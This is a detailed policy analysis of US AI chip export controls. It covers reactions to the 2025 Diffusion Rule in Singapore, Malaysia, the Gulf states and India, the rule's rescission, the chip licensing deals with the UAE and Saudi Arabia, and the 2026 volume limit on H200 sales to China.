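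Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry explained its plans the same day in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025). It wanted American cloud companies to keep operating in Singapore as universal validated end users, and it would support local companies that applied for national validated end user status. Washington had not told the ministry what a country had to do to change category.

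The ministry added that Nvidia's physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. A member of parliament pointed out that Nvidia had revenue of $91 billion in the nine months to October 2024, and 1% of that would buy about 36,000 H100s at $25,000 each. At that rate, Singapore would have reached its three-year cap in about a year. The rate is an upper limit, partly because some deliveries went to large cloud companies that could have applied for universal status.

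Nvidia billed about 22% of its sales to companies with operations in Singapore, and members of parliament asked whether buyers were using the country to evade US controls. Balakrishnan replied that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would act against companies that used deception to get around them. BIS required exempt allies to have measures against diversion, which may be why Singapore was not exempt, though BIS never gave that as the reason.

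Malaysia had more to lose but was equally restrained. In January, deputy trade minister Liew Chin Tong promised to "wait and see" and to consult the incoming administration, according to The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres* (2025). A month later he conceded that Malaysia might have difficulty developing AI data centers, but he said in The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025) that centers for e-commerce, media and data storage would carry on as before.

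But much of the expected growth was in AI. CSIS had expected Malaysia to become the world's third-largest data-center country by 2026. Nvidia and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL had a $4.3 billion partnership to build supercomputers and offer AI services over the internet.

By March, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, faced a different American request, to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Fortune (2025) reports that he set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. Malaysia later introduced its own export control on AI chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie found that the government had largely copied the list of controlled chips from US regulations.

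### The Gulf states

The Diffusion Rule would have been an improvement in some ways for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which already needed a license for every H100. CSIS expected the Emirates to welcome the clearer rules and thought the country was well placed to obtain national validated status for its companies.

But the cap was small compared with Gulf plans. G42 and the data-center operator Khazna were planning 406 megawatts of capacity, enough to power about six times as many H100s as the cap allowed, and had longer-term plans for 5,000 megawatts across the Middle East. Google was considering 3,000 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. Semafor's *UAE's Sheikh Tahnoon visits Trump as countries seek to deepen ties* (2025) reports that the coming restrictions threatened the Emirates' ambition to develop their own very large AI models.

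The Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, visited Washington in March 2025. The UAE Embassy's official account, *Tahnoon bin Zayed concludes official visit to Washington* (2025), describes a meeting with Trump about the two countries' partnership and investment opportunities. The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the Emirates were expected to push for changes to the Diffusion Rule. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research center, thought Sheikh Tahnoon's talks with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were probably about a separate agreement on AI.

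After the meeting with Trump, the Emirates announced they would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, then spoke of "very good and tangible progress" toward obtaining restricted chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *The UAE's USD 1.4 tn US investment might ease access*. The timing suggests that the Emirates hoped the investment would help them get the chips, but it does not prove that Washington had asked for it in return.

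### Washington as arbiter of computing power

All these governments, like those in the EU, faced the prospect that US officials would decide how much computing power a friendly country could have. They objected on grounds of status, predictability, sovereignty and fair competition.

A country's status under the rule mattered even where the cap would not have limited anyone for years. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who chaired an Israeli parliamentary committee, thought Washington was "signaling that Israel is not aligned with its vision" for AI. Ynet's *Left out of the future*, which quotes her, notes that Nvidia itself depends on its research center in Israel.

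The Biden administration answered these objections with two criteria for exempting allies, but it never publicly applied them to any country. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, later said the policy was never meant to capture "friends, allies and strategic partners", according to a news story on radio station WBOW's website. His claim is hard to reconcile with the rule, in which BIS deliberately put limits on partners such as Israel and India.

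The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) proposes exempting Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU, and telling other governments openly that they could earn the same treatment. The proposal would have left fewer countries under the caps and, at least in principle, answered Singapore's question about how to change category.

The cap was fixed for 2025 to 2027, so the complaint about predictability was stronger for later years. BIS said conditions were changing too quickly to set later figures, but that did not help the Swiss supercomputing center. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, adds that BIS's method for setting the allocations was unclear, so governments had little basis for predicting the next figure.

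The yearly revision that CSIS proposed could also have helped the partners if it raised the cap as chips improved. A regular review with a published formula would have addressed more of their complaint than a permanent cap.

A more basic objection was about sovereignty. CSIS expected India, the Gulf states and other wealthy capped countries to resent that their plans depended on "Washington's goodwill". But the United States already controlled nearly all advanced chips through the foreign direct product rule, so it could have restricted sales to any of these countries before 2025. With the cap, it showed that it was willing to use this power against friendly countries.

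Governments also feared that Washington would demand concessions unrelated to chips. Under the rule, countries could get a higher cap by giving security assurances, but later negotiators could have asked for much more. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington could ask India for lower trade barriers and a switch from Russian to American oil and gas. It warns against giving up valuable technology for minor concessions, such as larger purchases of American soybeans.

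Some governments and journalists in partner countries already seemed to expect this kind of bargaining. Switzerland had reportedly hired the same lobbyists for chips and tariffs, and Globes thought Washington might lift Israel's restrictions as part of a wider Middle East agreement. Neither example is evidence of American demands.

Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo defended the rule, saying that "managing national security risks requires trade-offs", according to Outlook Business. She argued that it protected American interests while giving allies access to advanced technology. The other governments did not necessarily dispute Washington's right to control its exports. Balakrishnan acknowledged that any of the world's roughly 200 countries could set its own export rules. But a small state had no other supplier of comparable chips.

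The Biden administration partly conceded the objection about fair competition. Euronews reported that national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the most advanced AI work in the United States and its closest allies, and stop it from moving abroad as the battery industry had. Indian and Israeli companies could therefore reasonably conclude that Washington meant to put them at a disadvantage. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) argues that the limits would have driven Indian talent and investment to exempt countries.

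The rule offered local companies national validated status, with a ceiling well above the country cap, and it also restricted American companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said in January that his company could comply fully. By late February, he was urging Trump to loosen the limits because they covered "many fast-growing and strategically vital markets" (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions*). Microsoft stood to gain from its rivals' difficulties but still preferred fewer restrictions on its own sales.

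### Public computing programs and national chips

CSIS predicted that governments under a cap would secure chips for national projects first, since licenses would go to whoever applied soonest. India expanded its public program, and by March 2026 it had 38,231 GPUs that start-ups and universities could rent for around 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour, according to IANS (2026). If all of them had been H100s imported under the 2025 rule, they would have used more than three-quarters of India's cap.

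India's cabinet had approved this program in March 2024, before the cap was announced, so the cap did not cause it. The program had a budget of about 100 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years and was meant mainly to give Indian researchers and small companies affordable computing power. The Takshashila Institution argued in July 2025 that the government should reconsider buying so many chips, since Indian companies could again import all they needed. But the shortage continued after the cap ended. The Free Press Journal's *'GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion'* reports that in 2026 Raghav Chadha, an Indian member of parliament, still called GPUs the biggest constraint on the country's AI plans, and blamed rising prices and global supply chain problems.

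The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted to mobilize €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which it presented as a way to catch up in AI. The plan built on an existing network of public supercomputers. Like India's program, the gigafactories could make researchers and companies less dependent on American cloud providers, but not on American export policy as long as the machines contained Nvidia or AMD chips.

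A domestic chip could do more, but it would take longer. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke in 2025 of developing an Indian GPU by 2029. The Takshashila Institution suggests this could be a response to American attempts to control the technology, though Vaishnaw did not give that as his reason. India would also need a factory able to make the chip. The government had approved ten semiconductor plants by March 2026, but they were for older chips or for packaging and testing. If TSMC made the Indian GPU with American tools, the foreign direct product rule could apply to it, as it does to Nvidia's chips.

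Chinese suppliers were outside Washington's control but had few chips to sell. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement a day later, Bloomberg reported. Even if all 3,000 had been the more powerful 910C, they would have provided less than 5% of the computing power Malaysia could have imported under its cap. BIS had already announced that it would not enforce the cap, so the project was unlikely to be an attempt to avoid it.

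A May 2026 planning paper for an international AI summit, by the Swiss communications office BAKOM (2026), cites American chip controls as an example of policies that could deepen divisions between countries, and sees a role for Switzerland in bridging them. The paper refers to US export policy in general, not specifically to the 2025 cap.

### Pax Silica

Several formerly capped countries also moved closer to Washington. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. It invited eight countries to the first meeting, according to Israel National News. Five of them (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom) had been exempt allies under the 2025 rule, while Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had faced caps. The Emirates formally joined in January 2026, and India followed in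 February.

The invitation eased Israel's complaint about its status. Finance minister Bezalel Smotrich called membership "a profound vote of confidence in the Israeli economy", and Israel National News contrasts it with the chip limits of January 2025. But the group's purpose is to reduce dependence on China. Its first agenda covered critical minerals, chip manufacturing, energy for data centers and logistics, none of which would give members an alternative to American AI chips.

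Joining did not by itself determine how many chips a member could buy. The Emirates still needed US approval for advanced chips until BIS moved them to the trusted group A:5 in July 2026. BIS justified the move by citing the US-Emirati military partnership and the Emirates' promise to prevent the misuse of American technology, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

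## The withdrawal of the rule and the agreements with Gulf states

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to begin complying with the Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to apply it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected that the rule burdened American companies and damaged diplomatic relations by reducing dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Partner governments had been making the diplomatic argument since January.

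In April, seven Republican senators had also asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would drive buyers to cheap Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nvidia had lobbied against it too. Commerce did not say how much weight it gave each complaint.

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, describes one as a checklist of 11 warning signs of diversion and seven checks that sellers should make. Another concerned training AI models for Chinese companies. In the third, BIS warned that anyone using or even storing Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking US law, because Huawei probably had them made with American technology without permission. Malaysian companies faced no cap on buying Nvidia chips, but they had a new reason to avoid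 Huawei's, the main Chinese alternative.

Commerce also promised a replacement rule. It sent a draft to White House reviewers in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports.

### Eighteen months on paper

An agency cannot repeal a regulation with a press release, so the caps remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. An exporter who read only the code would have concluded that they applied.

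Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then use special procedures for 60 days to reject it. Commerce had not sent the announcement to Congress or the GAO. It argued that it had only begun rescinding the earlier rule and told the public how it would use its enforcement staff in the meantime.

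In its decision of May 12, 2026, the GAO accepted part of this argument. The planned rescission was not ready for review, because Commerce had not taken the legal steps to carry it out. But the order not to enforce was final and affected every exporter, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The GAO also cited the department's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which did not fit Commerce's description of the order as an internal matter.

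The decision had little immediate effect because the GAO cannot force an agency to enforce a regulation. Congress could have passed a resolution rejecting the announcement, but that would have meant voting to put the caps into force, and such a resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Exporters had more reason to worry. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised them to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. For example, a seller that shipped 5,000 H100s to a company in Singapore in June 2025 would have exceeded the limit for small orders and formally needed a license. A later administration could in principle bring a case until June 2030, though the seller would have a good defense because it relied on a public announcement by the agency in charge. Pillsbury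 was also unsure how a replacement rule would treat such shipments.

The announcement also cast doubt on controls that the Trump administration wanted to keep. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent from § 744.23 of the regulations to § 742.6. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS received questions about whether the requirement still applied now that officials were ignoring the rule that had moved it. BIS answered on May 31, 2026, a year after the announcement. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS said that subsidiaries of companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau still needed a license wherever they operated.

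### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about other controls. In the same document, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Michael Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, lists the deletions by section number in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). They include the country caps, the license exceptions for exempt allies and for small orders, and the controls on model weights.

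Gayed also lists the entire validated end user system for data centers among the provisions removed. That system was older than the Diffusion Rule, so removing it did more than restore the earlier regulations. Data-center companies no longer had a published procedure for getting advance approval in return for strict security.

According to Morrison Foerster, the Diffusion Rule's license exception for companies that develop, make or store AI hardware survived, as did the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before 2025, an advanced chip made in Taiwan came under US law only if it was going to certain destinations or buyers. It now comes under US law wherever it is going, although sales to most destinations need no license. So BIS can restrict sales to another country just by adding a license requirement.

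BIS also restored the 2023 license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Buyers in most other countries could again import any number of chips, except in five countries for which the same rule introduced a new license requirement.

### Proposals for a replacement

Five days before the withdrawal, the Carnegie Endowment compared four possible policies. The US government could keep a system of country tiers, restrict chip exports to almost every country to preserve an American monopoly, repeal the rule without replacing it, or negotiate with each country separately.

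Carnegie preferred tiers but wanted to change them considerably. Israel, Switzerland and the remaining EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, would join the exempt allies, because they presented little risk of smuggling and were important markets for American cloud companies. India would stay in the middle group with a higher cap, for which Carnegie gave no figure, and could raise it further through an agreement with Washington. Most other countries would keep the 2025 cap, which Carnegie thought was enough to meet much of their commercial demand.

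Carnegie wanted to drop the 7% limit on the share of their computing power that American cloud companies could place in any one capped country, but keep the overall limit of 25%. It thought the 7% limit added little security beyond the other safeguards. The change would have mattered most in Malaysia.

Carnegie was stricter than the Biden administration on small orders. It suggested lowering the limit from about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year to about 300, then doubling it annually for three years to about 2,400. The tighter control would therefore have been temporary, but in the first year a smuggler would have needed almost six times as many shell companies to obtain the same number of chips.

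Carnegie argued against an American monopoly partly because it expected the US power supply to grow too slowly, so American companies would need sites in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. It also warned that Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls of chip-making machines if Washington restricted their supply of AI chips.

Repeal without replacement would have been easier to administer, but Carnegie expected it to become a game of "whack-a-mole". Smuggling through Southeast Asia had followed the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and if Washington acted there, smugglers might move to India or Latin America. The five countries BIS chose in November 2026 partly support this prediction, since they are Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. But a new control shows only where officials see a risk, and they could see one in several regions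 without smugglers having moved between them.

Carnegie objected that Washington had too few officials to negotiate separate deals. Four departments can review each license application, and disputes between them can in theory reach the president. After its slow talks over G42, the Biden administration never reached a broader agreement with the UAE government.

Jenner & Block thought the new administration might also choose a worldwide license requirement without tiers, or controls aimed only at smuggling centers such as those in Southeast Asia. The administration began with separate deals, first in the Gulf.

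### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed licenses after May 2025, because the requirement that covered them dated from 2023. President Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the withdrawal and in Abu Dhabi two days later, where he and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, presented plans for an AI campus with 5,000 megawatts of data-center capacity.

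The best-known figure for the UAE, 500,000 chips a year, comes from a Reuters report that week citing people familiar with a preliminary agreement. The agreement would run at least until 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would receive a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would receive the rest for their own data centers in the country. The White House did not include a chip count in its announcement, so 500,000 is best read as a reported ceiling from a draft rather than a published allowance or a record of sales.

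The White House announced some conditions. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Lutnick said American companies would run the data centers in the Emirates.

The licenses took longer. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had received permission in September to ship Nvidia GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of the older A100s to the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October that Commerce had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies there, after the UAE planned matching investments in the United States. G42 was not among the recipients and waited another month.

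### Saudi Arabia and the licenses of November 2025

The Saudi plans centered on Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. In May 2025, Nvidia announced that Humain would buy several hundred thousand of its chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. This was an agreement between two companies, and the chips still needed US licenses.

On November 19, a day after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The 35,000 figure comes from the US government, unlike the figure of 500,000. Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the details.

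The table converts the Gulf figures into TPP, at 60,000 per GB300 and 4,992 per A100, and compares them with the three-year country cap of 790 million:

| Allocation | Status | TPP | Country caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, 60,400 A100-equivalents | Licensed, September 2025 | 0.3 billion | 0.4 |
| Humain's first order, 18,000 GB300s | Company announcement, May 2025 | 1.1 billion | 1.4 |
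| G42, up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorized, November 2025 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Humain, up to 35,000 GB300s | Authorized, November 2025 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| G42's share of one year, 100,000 GB300s | Reported draft, May 2025 | 6 billion | 7.6 |
| All UAE buyers in one year, 500,000 GB300s | Reported draft, May 2025 | 30 billion | 38 |

A full allowance of 35,000 GB300s is equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. Neither G42 nor Humain could have bought that many under its country's cap, even if the cap had been doubled. Either company could have owned them as a national validated end user from April 2026, when its ceiling would have risen to 2.7 billion TPP. For a single company, the November licenses were therefore only a few months ahead of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the most closely supervised buyers.

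The reported UAE total is much larger. At 500,000 GB300s a year for three years, it would come to 90 billion TPP, about three-quarters of all the country caps in the world combined. That comparison overstates how much would have counted toward the UAE's cap, because four-fifths of the chips were for American companies, whose chips would have been exempt from it if the companies had universal validated status. The 7% limit would still have applied, so to place 400,000 GB300s in the UAE, those companies would together have needed computing power equivalent to roughly 22 million H100s worldwide.

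Reuters described the 500,000 as a number of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If the agreement counted chips, the computing power the UAE could import would grow with each generation. For example, 500,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips from 2026 have a total TPP of 70 billion, which is 89 times the cap BIS set in 2025. BIS avoided this problem by setting its cap in TPP, and Commerce avoided it in November by authorizing the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s.

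### Approvals and deliveries

Approvals in the Gulf are much better documented than deliveries. US law generally keeps information about individual export licenses confidential, and a company with permission to buy 35,000 chips may take years to install them or never buy them all. Even the running totals planned under the Diffusion Rule would have counted licenses rather than installed chips.

One of the few public counts of chips in place comes from Microsoft. By November 2025 it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. Converted by TPP, this is about 6,800 H100s, less than a seventh of one country's cap. Further chips licensed in September would roughly quadruple that amount, to about half the cap.

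Electricity needs are another rough check on the chip numbers. At about 1.9 kilowatts per GB300, 500,000 chips need 950 megawatts, not counting cooling. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a data center that G42 is building on the campus for OpenAI and Oracle, was to have 200 megawatts in 2026, enough for about 105,000 GB300s. The Emirates therefore could not have used close to 500,000 chips at this site in its first year, even if the US had allowed it. The 500,000 figure makes more sense as an allowance for a campus of 5,000 megawatts.

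### A negotiated amount and a published cap

The Diffusion Rule's terms were public, which was an advantage for data-center companies. A buyer in Riyadh could read the cap, the ceilings for validated companies and the conditions before ordering chips. By contrast, G42 had to wait six months after the Abu Dhabi announcement for permission to buy about a third of its reported annual share, with little public indication of what Commerce required.

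However, published terms were reliable only as long as the government stood by them. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months, so a company that had started preparing for validated status in January would have wasted its effort. A deal that two leaders have announced in person may be harder to drop, especially when the other side is investing heavily in return, but it can still change if the leaders' relationship does.

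Once BIS stopped enforcing the caps, companies in Poland, Switzerland and India generally needed no license for an H100, so their governments had nothing to negotiate. The Gulf states were bargaining for relief from a requirement that most US partners did not face. Treatment was more unequal among the countries that did need licenses. Vietnam, like the UAE, had needed them since 2023, but its officials could not look up what they would have to offer for 35,000 chips, or whether the same offer would bring the same result.

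Secret terms also raise suspicion. *The New York Times* reported in September 2025 that MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, had used $2 billion of a digital currency from the Trump family's company, World Liberty Financial, to make an investment. MGX's plan became public two weeks before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was offered in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. A fixed formula for allocating chips would have left officials with less discretion for others to question.

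Negotiation gave Washington more leverage than the Diffusion Rule would have. Under the rule, the UAE would have had to give assurances only if it wanted more than 50,000 H100s. In 2025 it needed permission for every large shipment, and the Trump administration obtained security commitments and promises to invest in American data centers. The Carnegie Endowment had wanted Washington to demand that Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. The White House did not list this among the UAE's commitments, though G42 had already given up its Chinese holdings under the earlier arrangement with the Biden administration.

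Much of that leverage depended on the license requirement, which ended for the UAE when BIS moved the country to the trusted group A:5 in July 2026. The export regulations generally release buyers from license conditions once the same goods can be shipped without a license, so G42's reporting duties may now depend on what the two governments agreed. BIS could move the UAE back to its old group if it found that chips were being diverted, but that would be a public break with a partner and a much bigger step than delaying one license.

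## The January 2026 volume limit on chip sales to China

The Trump administration replaced a near-total ban on selling advanced AI chips to China with a limit on volume. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS turned this into a regulation that took effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial.

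The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,830 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it, at 36,000.

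BIS now reviews applications to export these chips to China and Macau case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, but it can still refuse a sale that meets all of them. The presumption of denial remains for Russia, Iran and the other arms-embargoed countries, and for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. Alibaba might therefore get approval for H200s in a Shanghai data center, but an application for its data centers in Malaysia would normally be refused.

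### Half of US sales

Under the volume condition, exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume that customers in the United States have bought for use in the country. BIS measures both volumes in TPP, which for a single product gives the same result as counting chips. The US total covers purchases from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the license application.

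BIS did not publish the resulting number, so outsiders have had to estimate it. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from about 2 million H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and assumes that 85% went to US customers:

2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000 H200s

That is about 13.5 billion TPP, or 17 times the 2025 country cap. If US customers bought another 100,000 H200s, the limit for China would rise by 50,000, which is equal to another country cap. AMD's MI325X has its own, much smaller limit, and the two limits together come to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS expected BIS to approve only these two chips. If BIS also approved the H100 and every other chip below the thresholds, the total could reach 2.3 million.

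If Nvidia designed a chip only for China, as it did with the H800, that chip would have no US sales and therefore a limit of zero.

The law firm Covington (2026) describes the 50% condition as a limit on the chips exported "under the license", which could let several licenses each use the full amount. But the regulation refers to exports to China or Macau without mentioning a particular license, so a single running total across all licenses is the more natural reading.

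The limit is also softer than the country cap was. An application to sell China more than 50% goes back to a presumption of denial, whereas applications above the cap faced a stricter policy of denial. CNAS calls the rule a statement of current policy because the administration could approve more whenever it liked.

### The other conditions and the tariff

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, finds little public evidence that selling existing H200s would break this condition. Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in stock in late 2025 and had made another 250,000 by early March 2026, so it could have filled the estimated limit without making any more.

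New production is harder to justify because the H200 and the B200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, which was in short supply. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the computing power of those H200s. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the rule would block most exports if BIS applied it faithfully and would solve none of the original security problems if BIS applied it loosely.

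The chips also may not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers who rent the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of any remote customers from China or seven other countries.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that BIS has almost no way to enforce these promises once the chips are in China. BIS could refuse future sales, but that would matter little to a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips. CNAS adds that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, whatever they have promised an American supplier.

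Testing is easier to enforce because it happens before export. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. The new review policy covers only exports from the United States. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to import the chips before it can send them to China. A presidential proclamation of January 14 put a 25% tariff on such imports.

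The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and CNAS suggests that sending the chips through an American laboratory may be a way around this ban. IAPS thought courts might object to the arrangement, though Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue. IAPS estimated that the tariff would raise at most $6.75 billion, about 0.13% of a year's federal tax revenue.

### A moving limit and a fixed cap

Unlike a fixed number, a limit tied to US sales can grow with the market, but only while US customers keep buying the same chip. IFP counts 791,000 H100s and H200s sold in the third quarter of 2024 and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for US customers, they would have added 11,500 to China's limit. IAPS expected the limit to rise at first by 150,000 a quarter, which looks far too high given these sales.

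In practice, China's limit is now almost as fixed as the country cap was. CNAS notes that the US lead would widen if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed the same. China also has to use older chips, whereas a capped country could have filled its allocation with Nvidia's latest chips.

The two designs would differ much more if BIS raised the performance thresholds. McGuire estimates that the 50% formula would then allow China 2.5 million GB300s in 2027. That is 150 billion TPP, more than all the country caps of 2025 combined. Officials could allow this volume just by making a newer chip eligible, whereas a fixed cap would have required them to choose and defend a number that large.

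The fixed cap was easier to check because BIS could have compared its own license records with a published figure. To check China's limit, it also needs to know how many chips went to US customers for use in the United States. It gets that information from the exporter, but a manufacturer may not know where a server company or cloud provider installed its chips. If the US share of H200 sales were 75% instead of 85%, China's limit would fall by 100,000 chips, or two country caps. IFP's estimates of the limit range from 787,000 to one million chips.

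The count of exports to China should be more complete than the count for a capped country would have been under the Diffusion Rule, because every H200 exported to China needs a license, while the rule exempted small orders. Neither count includes smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The limits also had different purposes. BIS intended the country cap to control where large clusters were built and to reduce diversion. It intended the conditions for China to keep that country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and to protect American customers' supply. A ratio suits the aim of limiting China's capabilities relative to those of the United States, but it does little to keep China from training a powerful model. Running at 40% of their theoretical peak, 850,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days.

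The chip sales would also add a great deal to China's own production, which CNAS put at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s for 2026, less than half the limit. IFP's estimate is lower still. McGuire describes the decision as a break with the policy since 2022 of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw more danger in giving up the market. He called doing so "a disservice to our country" in an April 2026 podcast, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

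### What Washington approved

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish details of the normally confidential licenses for chip sales to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026.

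That total is very close to CNAS's estimate of what the 50% condition would allow for the H200 and MI325X together. If nearly all the approved chips were of these two types, BIS had licensed almost all of that amount within six months. Without the official US sales figures, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether BIS stayed within the limit.

BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Particle.news' *U.S. Weighs 75,000-Unit Cap on China AI Chips* describes an earlier plan to limit each Chinese buyer to 75,000 chips. Tencent's total is twice that, so if BIS adopted this limit, it did not apply it to whole corporate groups.

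The committee objected that all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips, and some of the approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Mast's committee also said that Nvidia had proposed using possible smuggling fronts in some of the sales. Three people told The Information that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

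### What reached China

Far fewer chips arrived than the limit allowed, mainly because Beijing did not want them in large numbers. In January 2026, Chinese customs told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

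In August, China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent, approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US-licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong may be the only place that suits both governments, because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

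By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for running finished models, and might approve fewer than 200,000 H200 imports in total. Demand was strong, and an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier.

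Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would have bought about 89,000 H200s. If the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, they would have cost more than $16 billion at that price, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of them as sales.

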